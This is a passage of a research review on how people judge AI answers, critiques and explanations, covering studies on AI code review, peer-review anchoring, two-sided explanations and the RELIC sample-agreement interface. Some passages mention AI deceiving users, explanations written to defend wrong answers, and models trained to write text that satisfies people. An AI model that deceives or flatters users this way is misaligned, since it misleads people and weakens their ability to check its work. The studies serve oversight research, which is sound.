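*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers completed 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. For a third of the reviews, the developers started without an existing review, and for another third they started from a review by ChatGPT. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as AI-written.

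Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT reported. Their final reviews listed 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 for developers who started without a ChatGPT review, but the increase was in minor issues. The median developer found half of the planted problems with or without ChatGPT's review, although those reviews pointed out 42% of them on average. Developers with ChatGPT's help mostly commented on the lines it had flagged and found few of the problems it had missed. ChatGPT missed a serious bug in which a program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

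Neither the AI reviews nor the complete ones saved time, because developers still had to understand and check each comment. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. The person would then search the whole program before seeing the critique, although this would add work for an ordinary user who wanted a quick answer.

A very small study of scientific peer review hints at the same effect. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) chose one paper that the AI conference ICLR had rejected in 2025. Its four original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique of the paper without a rating, and four newly recruited people read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The average changed little, from 5.75 to 5.25, but the gap between the highest and lowest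 ratings shrank from five points to one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored readers near a borderline rating. However, they studied only one paper, and no comparable group rated it without the critique. Two of the four readers never opened the paper, so the critique was nearly all the information they had. ChatGPT found no fault with its own critique but inferred an 8 from it, so the text did not point to one obvious rating. If anchoring caused the agreement, an editor could mistake four ratings based on one critique for four independent judgements.

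### How developers respond to AI comments at work

Programmers now routinely receive AI critiques. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer proposes a change in a pull request, and other people or AI tools comment on it before it becomes part of the project. The share of AI comments that developers appear to accept depends heavily on what researchers count.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 AI comments on 341 Python projects and counted those that someone had marked as resolved. Trębacz and colleagues counted how often authors changed their code after a comment from OpenAI's reviewer. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations and counted the code suggestions that developers adopted.

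| Response counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Someone marked the comment as resolved | 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor, 54.8% for Codex |
| The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Developers adopted the suggested code | 16.6% for AI reviewers, 56.5% for human reviewers |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the projects and tools differ. Part of the gap may also exist because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, or fix the problem in another way. Zhong and colleagues found that 85% to 87% of conversations started by AI reviewers ended without a reply, so it's usually unknown why developers handled a comment as they did.

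More importantly, none of these rates separates right comments from wrong ones, so they don't show how well developers judged the comments. The closest evidence comes from Cynthia and colleagues, who read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 67 of them, developers rejected the comment as incorrect, and in another 112 they explained that the code was deliberately written that way. In one discussion outside those 67, the AI had warned about a possible problem with an input, and the developer replied that the code already handled it four lines above.

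These discussions can't provide a false-flaw rate, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. They also don't show how often developers acted on a false flaw and marked the comment as resolved. Comments with ready-made replacement code were useful more often by the study's measure (75.5%) than those without it (64.6%), but this may be only because developers found them easier to accept. In Zhong and colleagues' data, adopted AI suggestions increased code size and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did.

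Missing context is a common source of error. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that AI reviews can give incorrect feedback because they don't account for a project's unwritten rules or relevant code elsewhere. It also lists missed issues and too many comments as problems.

Trębacz and colleagues addressed these problems by letting OpenAI's reviewer read the whole project and run code. In their tests with GPT-5, this helped it find more of the serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. They considered CriticGPT, which saw only short pieces of code, unsuitable for practical use. They also accepted somewhat more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. More than 80% of reactions to the new reviewer's comments were positive, although a reaction shows only whether a developer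 liked a comment.

Because of this choice, it matters more how people interpret a review with no comments. Suppose that 20 of 100 changes contain a serious bug, and that a reviewer flags half of those and 4 of the 80 correct changes. Of the 86 changes without a comment, 10 have one, so a clean review lowers the chance of a serious bug only from 20% to about 12%. Trębacz reports that people at OpenAI have already begun to rely on the reviewer as verification, and warns that they could take a clean review to mean the code is safe to deploy.

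## GPT-4 helping people to check GPT-4's answers

A user who reads a critique still has to work out whether the flaw it describes is real. A model can help with this by answering follow-up questions or suggesting what to look up. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of help in two experiments with people, most of whom had no training in the subjects covered. The researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right 75% of the time, and people with either kind of help did no better on average than if they had always accepted its answer.

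### Questioning the assistant

The first experiment had 192 online participants and used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Each person answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers had tested GPT-3.5 on all the questions beforehand, and they gave each participant three it had answered correctly and one it had got wrong.

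Participants first said how likely each option was to be right. Half of them read the model's argument for each option. Everyone then questioned the model, without using other sources, and gave final probabilities. The instructions suggested clearing the conversation and asking again, because the model tended to repeat its earlier mistakes. People typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

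Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's own 75%. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants were much less accurate when the model's earlier answer was wrong, which these averages do not show. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 such cases, or 38%. The overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model had been right. They did respond to some signs of error. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the model's answer would typically have moved to 82% if it was right and to 69% if it was wrong.

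Reading both arguments made people more cautious about the model's answer. Starting from 50% confidence in it, they would have moved to about 74%, compared with 83% for the other group. In an unplanned analysis, they were also more accurate when the model was wrong, without a comparable loss when it was right. But their final probabilities had a worse Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). The other group trusted the model more, which helped on the three out of four questions where the model was right. Explanations that argue for and against an answer could have the same drawback when most answers are right.

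The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people overcame the model's error. In 40 of them, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from the replies, or both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer in that conversation. These participants benefited from the same variation that sample agreement measures, and would not have had this help if the model had repeated its error consistently. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would also fail against a model that was good at deceiving people.

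In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked with a model did better on factual exam questions than either the model or unaided people. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that participants who sent more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. This might be because people answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest, though harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. Someone who defers like this does better than the model alone only if they know things that the model doesn't.

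### Researching GPT-4's answers online

The second experiment allowed much more thorough checking. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who had already done a short version of the task carefully, and paid them $17.50 per question. Each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, they did the following:

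1. They gave a probability for each option.
2. They read a long answer by GPT-4 and gave new probabilities. One group also read a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave final probabilities.

One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. GPT-4 chose the first, explaining that this option used the word for crying while the second used the word for screaming. Its guidance gave high priority to looking up those two words. It also suggested checking the translation of "At the funeral, I", which was the same in both options.

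The guidance did not help. The table includes a separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing anything from GPT-4.

| What people had | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, with GPT-4's guidance | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research only | 73% | 12 points |

The researchers ran the experiment in two waves. Among the first 67 people, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse (72% versus 74%). For the other 39, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and changed the instructions. The groups then no longer differed significantly, but the second wave was small, so it's unclear whether the changes removed the harm.

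When GPT-4 was right, people who had its guidance moved less towards its answer than people who didn't, so the guidance made them less sure of right answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer equally, so the guidance didn't protect people from its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues offer several explanations. The list gave people more to read and may have divided their attention. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions, and only half of the high-priority ones, would help a non-expert. The topics may also have been too specialised to learn in 20 minutes. But for every wrong answer, the experts found at least one suggestion that could have led a non-expert towards the truth.

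### How confirmation bias can defeat a cue

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. Unlike someone who is merely anchored, a person with this bias may look at plenty of new evidence and become more convinced of a mistaken belief.

This can happen easily with a long AI answer. The user has no view of their own, so the AI's answer becomes their starting belief. When they check some of its claims, most turn out to be true even if the conclusion is wrong, and each confirmed claim feels like support. In the Lojban example, a participant could confirm that "At the funeral, I" was correctly translated and feel surer of GPT-4's choice, although this would not help them tell which option was better. A critique can fail in the same way. If it raises three minor complaints and the user finds that none of them matters,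 they may take this as evidence that the answer is right.

The participants' confidence fits this account. They became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their own research, even when those answers were wrong and even when they could earn the bonus. Asking for a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer did little to protect them, since most had almost no basis for an estimate. On average, the first probability they gave was only slightly above 50%.

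A rise in confidence isn't always a sign of bias, however. Suppose a reader gives an answer a 75% chance of being right. The answer makes five claims, which are all true if it is right, and exactly one is false if it is wrong. The reader checks one claim at random. If the claim is true, their confidence should rise to 79%, and if it is false, it should fall to zero. A careful reader will therefore often become more confident in a wrong answer. But over many wrong answers, four checks in five will find a true claim, so the reader's average confidence should fall to 63%, whereas the participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose.

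This suggests that they gave supporting evidence too much weight, but confirmation bias may not be the only reason. On some questions, confusing source material may have misled GPT-4 and could also have misled people who searched for it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to do the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, then compare results on the questions it got wrong. The ten people who worked without AI were not part of the random assignment and were too few for a reliable comparison. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have kept people's accuracy close to GPT-4's, which would help weak researchers but limit strong ones.

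The bias was also only partial. As in the first experiment, people moved towards wrong answers less than towards right ones, so they picked up some signs of error.

### Noticing an error but trusting the next answer

A cue could have a lasting benefit if seeing one error made people more careful with later answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn this way. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an AI. One question was which is smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size.

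The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the AI always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how often participants adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation (the switch fraction).

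| Participants and feedback | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, and the other two from a third experiment with 420. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference, even after four wrong answers in a row. With feedback, it made a large difference, but 61% of unsure participants gave in to an assistant that had just been wrong four times.

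In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with people who got no feedback, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right but only 48% if it was wrong. Many rejected the unhelpful assistant's false claims but then trusted it as much as others trusted the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. In the second experiment, participants rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one, but followed it just as much.

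A critique that exposes an error may therefore protect the user from that one answer but not from later errors. These participants didn't adjust their trust even after four mistakes. One mistake would have been little reason to, since an assistant that is right nine times in ten will still make some. The feedback that did change their behaviour came from the experimenters and was always correct, whereas a critique comes from an AI and may be false. To help users learn from errors, a product would probably have to confirm which answers had been wrong, for example by running the code or checking a source, and show that record beside later answers.

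A fourth experiment, with feedback, suggests that trust starts high and falls if the assistant makes mistakes. In the first conversation, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. By the fifth, 90% adopted the AI's answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time.

Results may differ in everyday use because the AI was arguing for false answers on purpose, all five conversations took place in one session, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. Someone who relies on an assistant at work for months would have more chances to learn where it fails, if they find out when it was wrong.

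### Putting the evidence beside the AI's text

A display can give people the relevant evidence instead of asking them to search for it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, one of which was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each came with a certainty score and two short documents that participants could open with a click. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

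One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. A third group saw only the verdict and the score, repeated in a sentence.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

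Overall, 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of participants clicked on them. Warren and colleagues suggest that more people looked at the evidence here because the documents were in the same window, and perhaps also because fact-checking seemed more important than ordinary question answering.

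The AI's explanations made little difference to people's decisions. The differences in how often people used right or wrong verdicts could have been due to chance, although participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none. Explanations also led people to read less of the evidence. This did no measurable harm here, and some participants said comparing the explanation with the documents helped them spot mistakes in the AI's reasoning. But everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself improved decisions. Participants could also choose more research without penalty, which would make rejecting a wrong verdict easier for them than for someone who needs an answer immediately.

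AI explanations were more harmful when they replaced the source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge whether an AI had extracted facts correctly from science articles. About 30% of the extracted facts were wrong. Participants saw the full article, three relevant passages from it, or an AI explanation. Those who saw passages were about as accurate as those who saw the full article, and faster. Those who saw explanations were also fast, but they accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, so the explanations were closer to defences than critiques.

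In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran experiments that separated the evidence an AI found from the AI's opinion of it. Their AI searched the web and rated whether a sentence was accurate. They sampled it 50 times for each sentence and used how often the samples agreed to decide which sentences people should check. People were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower.

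The researchers then showed people different parts of the AI's output for these sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's rating was right, and did not lower it where the rating was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and ratings raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. In those cases, the overall rating alone did not significantly reduce accuracy, but showing it with reasons or a confidence score did. This is consistent with people treating the added material as confirmation of the rating.

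In a later round, when raters had more practice, they scored 82.7% without help on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the evidence, reasoning, ratings and confidence together made raters less accurate than they were without help.

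## Showing the case against an answer beside the case for it

People who can't check an answer often have only the AI's explanation to judge it by, and most explanations only give reasons why the answer is right. A two-sided explanation also gives reasons why it might be wrong. In the GPT-3.5 experiment described in the last section, reading arguments for both options helped people when the model was wrong but made their stated probabilities less accurate overall. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared a two-sided explanation with the kinds chatbots usually give.

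### Five ways to present an exam answer

The researchers recruited high-school graduates online, about 25 for each of five displays. Each person judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry were correct. Four of the answers were wrong. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, so participants had learned enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Everyone got the same four problems plus four drawn at random. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

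DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, produced all the answers. Each participant saw one of these displays:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with its reasoning trace, which is the working that R1 wrote before answering;
- the answer with a short summary of the trace by another model, similar to what commercial chatbots show;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation by a related model, DeepSeek V3, which had instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even if it wasn't;
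- the answer with a two-sided explanation by DeepSeek V3, with up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect.

The model had to write objections even to right answers. In one example, R1 correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The case against this answer was that a sign error in one step would give π²/4 + 2, and that forgetting a factor of one half would give a value not among the options. R1 had made neither mistake. A reader who knows some calculus might notice that these objections are hypothetical, but another reader might just see that a lot can go wrong.

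Palod and colleagues' main measure was false trust, the share of the answers a person accepted that were in fact wrong.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted overall | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
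| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The two-sided explanation had the lowest false trust, and people who saw it accepted the fewest wrong answers. They accepted right answers 20.8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference was 21.0 points for people who saw the reasoning trace and 6.2 for those who saw the answer alone. The two-sided explanation and the trace seem to have helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but people who saw the two-sided explanation were less willing to accept any answer. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that the two-sided explanation was the only display that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations increased false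 trust, but in its table false trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with none.

The differences are also small for an experiment of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven answers and could easily be due to chance.

### What false trust leaves out

Suppose an AI gives ten answers, five right and five wrong, and a user accepts four of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Two of the six accepted answers are wrong, so false trust is 33%. The user judged seven answers correctly, accepting four right ones and rejecting three wrong ones.

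Now suppose the user becomes so cautious that they accept only the answer they are surest of, which is right. False trust falls to zero, but the user now rejects four right answers and has judged only six of the ten answers correctly. If the user instead rejected half of the six accepted answers at random, they would on average keep two right ones and one wrong one, and false trust would still be 33%. False trust falls when people keep only the answers that convince them most, even if they reject many right ones.

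False trust can also fall while people accept more wrong answers. People who saw a one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the answer alone (58.0% against 54.2%), but they had lower false trust because their acceptance of right answers rose by even more.

People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. The two-sided explanation therefore did not lower false trust merely by making people accept fewer answers. Compared with a one-sided explanation, it lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 percentage points, but also lowered acceptance of right answers by 6.3 points.

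This trade-off was worthwhile when half of the answers were wrong. If an AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, replacing the one-sided explanation with the two-sided one would prevent people from accepting about 11 wrong answers in every 1,000 answers, but make them reject about 57 more right ones. The two displays would lead to the same number of correct judgements if the AI were right about 64% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably accept more answers from an AI they knew to be better.

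### Who benefited from the objections

Participants also reported how well they knew each problem. When they thought they could solve it with more time, 64% of their judgements were correct with the two-sided explanation, 61% with the one-sided one and 47% with the answer alone. When they said they could not solve it, 59% were correct with the reasoning trace, 57% with the two-sided explanation and 47% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer immediately, 80% were correct with no explanation, but 62% with the two-sided one.

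These groups were small, but the pattern makes sense. Someone with partial knowledge can use an objection as a hint about what to check, while someone who already knows the answer gains little from it and may start to doubt a correct judgement.

People's ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said this of the trace, the only display that showed R1's own working, in 57% of cases. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they didn't, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. But with the two-sided explanation, people judged better when they found it helpful (64% correct) than when they didn't (51%).

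Palod and colleagues suggest that traces persuade because they resemble a human expert's working, and that one-sided explanations persuade because developers train models to write text that satisfies people. They compare the two-sided explanation to peer review, in which an editor reads about a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding. Their account fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The two-sided explanation was also longer, and people may have judged more carefully because they had more to read.

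### Arguments for and against factual claims

An earlier experiment found a clearer benefit and a clearer drawback. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to be hard to judge, and half were false. For each claim, GPT-3.5 read ten relevant Wikipedia passages and explained whether the claim was true, reaching the right verdict 78% of the time. For the two-sided display, it wrote one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, and the researchers left out its verdict. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

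| What people saw | Where GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Where GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| A one-sided explanation with the verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and a one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who saw a one-sided explanation of a wrong verdict from GPT-3.5 did worse than people who had no help. Showing arguments for both sides removed this harm but lowered accuracy by 14 points when the verdict was right. Both changes were statistically significant, although each group had only 16 people. Because GPT-3.5 was usually right, overall accuracy works out to about 69% for people who saw both sides and 74% for those who saw one.

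Part of the drawback may come from hiding the verdict, because people who saw both sides had to choose between them, while those who saw one side could adopt it. Showing both arguments also worked no better than showing the Wikipedia passages, although people needed about two and a half minutes per claim to read the passages, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

A case against a claim can be so weak that it supports the claim. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. GPT-3.5 argued against it by saying that people had proposed future missions, so more than one spacecraft must have visited, and that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. In other cases, GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the wrong side, so both arguments led to the same verdict. Participants mentioned such agreement in about a quarter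 of the reasons they gave for their decisions.

The other claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins, but he ranks fifth. GPT-3.5 repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim, and wrote that he was fifth when arguing against it. Both arguments were fluent and had no obvious mistakes, so a reader who didn't know the ranking could only guess. Showing both sides helps most when the model can't easily defend the wrong one, so it would help less with a model that writes better arguments for false claims.

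If people kept judging as they did here, two-sided arguments would produce more correct judgements than one-sided explanations only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time, which is close to the break-even point in Palod and colleagues' experiment. If accepting a wrong answer did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even points would rise to about 82% here and 84% in theirs. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, a two-sided display would therefore make sense mainly where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful, or where people can check the objections instead of just weighing them.

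### Naming an alternative that is no better

A display can also name another answer and explain why the AI chose its own instead. Researchers call this a contrastive explanation, though Si and colleagues also use the term for their two-sided arguments. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of the first kind in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters.

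One character was Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Some participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that the AI suggested pilates because it was better for flexibility. A separate model, trained on ordinary people's choices, had predicted that resistance training would be the popular choice. Other participants saw a conventional explanation that listed only the reasons for choosing pilates.

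The simulated AI was right 71% of the time. When it was wrong, people followed it in 58% of cases with either explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because the alternative was even worse. They had programmed the AI to make the mistake that people were most likely to make, so the alternative was the next most popular wrong choice. A participant who compared the two carefully would therefore have had good reason to stay with the AI's mistake.

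The text also always supported the AI's choice. It named a competing answer but gave no real case against the AI's, so the result doesn't show that objections fail to reduce overreliance, though it does show that a poor second option helps little. A product that shows a model's second-ranked answer could have the same problem, because the model may have ranked the right answer third or never produced it.

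Another group chose an exercise first, and the AI then explained why its suggestion was better than theirs. This group followed the AI's wrong suggestions 59% of the time. Earlier studies had found that people rely less on wrong advice if they answer first. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the AI's criticism of people's choices was persuasive enough to cancel this benefit. An AI can therefore increase overreliance by criticizing the user's answer instead of its own.

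The contrastive explanations did help people learn. On later questions without AI, people who had seen the predicted alternative chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen conventional explanations and 32% for those who had never had AI help.

### Asking users to question an AI's plan

A system can also prompt users to build the case against an answer themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans. One had an incorrect step, one left out a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, so they contained the same errors.

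After first rating the plan and draft, each person did one of the following before giving a final judgement:

- In the assumptions group, they picked a step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in choosing it. They could select from options written by GPT-4o, one of which was a decoy, or write their own.
- In the "what if" group, they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
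- A third group answered both kinds of question.
- The control group just clicked a button to proceed.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore suggests that asking about assumptions works better than asking "what if", but it does not establish that it works better than asking nothing.

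The assumptions group also had the lowest underreliance, and the control group had the highest. These differences could have been due to chance, but nothing suggested that asking about assumptions made people reject sound work more often.

A further analysis makes the ranking less certain. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the tasks and participants' traits, the order of the groups reversed. The assumptions group had the lowest estimated accuracy (33%) and the "what if" group the highest (58%). In this analysis, people also appeared more accurate on flawed tasks than on sound ones, again the opposite of the main results. The researchers may have accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate responses, but the paper doesn't resolve the conflict.

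If the main results are right, the content of the questions may explain them. A user can compare an assumption with the task they set. In a separate interview study, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start, then looked for assumptions and realised the AI had assumed access to information that the source material didn't contain. Imagining that a step fails takes more effort and shows how much the step matters, but not whether it is correct. As in Palod and colleagues' experiment, people's impressions didn't match the results. They rated the two kinds of question together as more helpful than either alone, though the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

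### Whether visible self-criticism raises trust

A list of faults might also make people trust an answer more, both because of the confirmation bias described in the last section and because the list can make the system look careful. Some extra trust is reasonable if the critic usually finds serious faults when they exist, but a model that always has to list objections will produce minor ones for wrong answers too.

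Palod and colleagues' results are some evidence against a general effect of this kind. People accepted no more answers overall with the two-sided explanation than with no explanation, and they accepted fewer wrong ones. But these averages could hide opposite effects, with strong objections lowering trust and weak ones raising it. The two-sided explanation also included a defence of each answer, so the results don't isolate the effect of the criticism. A direct test would compare how often people accept the same wrong answers when shown no critique, a trivial one or a serious one.

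Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, came closer to such a test by measuring trust repeatedly. Participants answered 30 questions with advice from a simulated AI. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. After each question, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Their trust strongly affected whether they followed its next piece of advice. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

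The researchers then added one or two reasons, written by GPT-4o, why the AI's answer might be wrong. A typical message stated that bronchitis was probably the correct diagnosis but mentioned other possibilities. Some participants saw such reasons with every answer, others saw them only when their trust was 9 or 10, and a third group never saw them.

Showing people reasons against the AI's answer only when their trust was high reduced overreliance at those times by 10% to 23% and made final decisions 8% to 20% more accurate. Showing the reasons every time helped less. When the AI stated more confidence than its accuracy justified, people with high trust did worse if they always saw the reasons than if they never did.

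That last result could be explained by visible self-criticism making an unreliable system look careful. Srinivasan and Thomason's simpler explanation is that people stop examining objections that appear every time. The experiment can't separate the two. Constant criticism could also have changed who reached a trust of 9 or 10, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may not be comparable.

Some of the benefit might come simply from interrupting people. In another of the experiments, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced overreliance, even though they saw no objections.

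Showing objections only when trust is high would also lead people to reject fewer right answers, because they would not see objections when they were already inclined to reject the AI's advice. When trust was low, the researchers instead showed reasons supporting the answer, which reduced underreliance. Using both methods together gave the most accurate decisions overall. But a product would need a way to measure how much its user trusts it. The researchers asked people after every question, which few users would tolerate, and they could not infer trust from people's behaviour accurately enough to replace asking.

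## RELIC: marking the claims that repeated answers support

Sample agreement, unlike a critique, gives users no objections to judge. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) describes an experimental interface for long answers that marks individual facts to show how many other samples support them.

The researchers first watched five people check answers in OpenAI's Playground, a page for trying out models. All five generated several samples per question, up to five, but found them hard to compare. One said that even with ten samples, they would pick three at random to read.

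### From samples to marked claims

RELIC automates the comparison as follows:

1. The user enters a prompt, such as a request for someone's biography. RELIC displays one response and draws more samples from the same model with the same prompt.
2. A language model splits the displayed response into short claims that each state one fact.
3. RELIC tests whether each sample entails each claim, which means that the claim must be true if the sample is. It then shows how many samples support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
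4. To find alternatives, RELIC turns each claim into a question, such as "When was she born?", and a second model looks for the answer in every sample. RELIC groups answers that mean the same thing.

Splitting the response into claims matters because long texts rarely match as a whole. In one of the researchers' tests, biographies by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, contained 26 claims on average. Two such biographies could agree on 20 facts and still not mean the same thing. But checking each claim takes a lot of computing, since comparing 26 claims against 20 samples requires 520 comparisons, in addition to generating the samples.

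Suppose the displayed answer states that a sculptor was born in 1936, and RELIC draws ten more samples.

| Samples | What they state | Relation to "born in 1936" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Born in 1936 | Support |
| 3 | Born on 4 March 1936 | Support |
| 2 | Born in 1932 | Contradict |
| 1 | No birth date | Neither |

Seven of the ten samples support the claim, so RELIC would show 70% support. A program that compared wording would get this wrong, because "born in 1932" contradicts "born in 1936" despite differing by only one digit, while "born on 4 March 1936" looks less similar but supports the claim.

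Entailment also works in only one direction, so precise claims tend to get less support than vague ones. The full date entails the year, but not the reverse. If the displayed answer had given the full date, only three samples would have supported it, even though the model's confidence in the year would have been the same.

The 70% is a rough estimate of how often the model answers 1936, not of how likely 1936 is to be correct. A model that gives 1936 anywhere from about 40% to 89% of the time could plausibly give it in seven out of ten samples.

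### Opening a claim and reading the evidence

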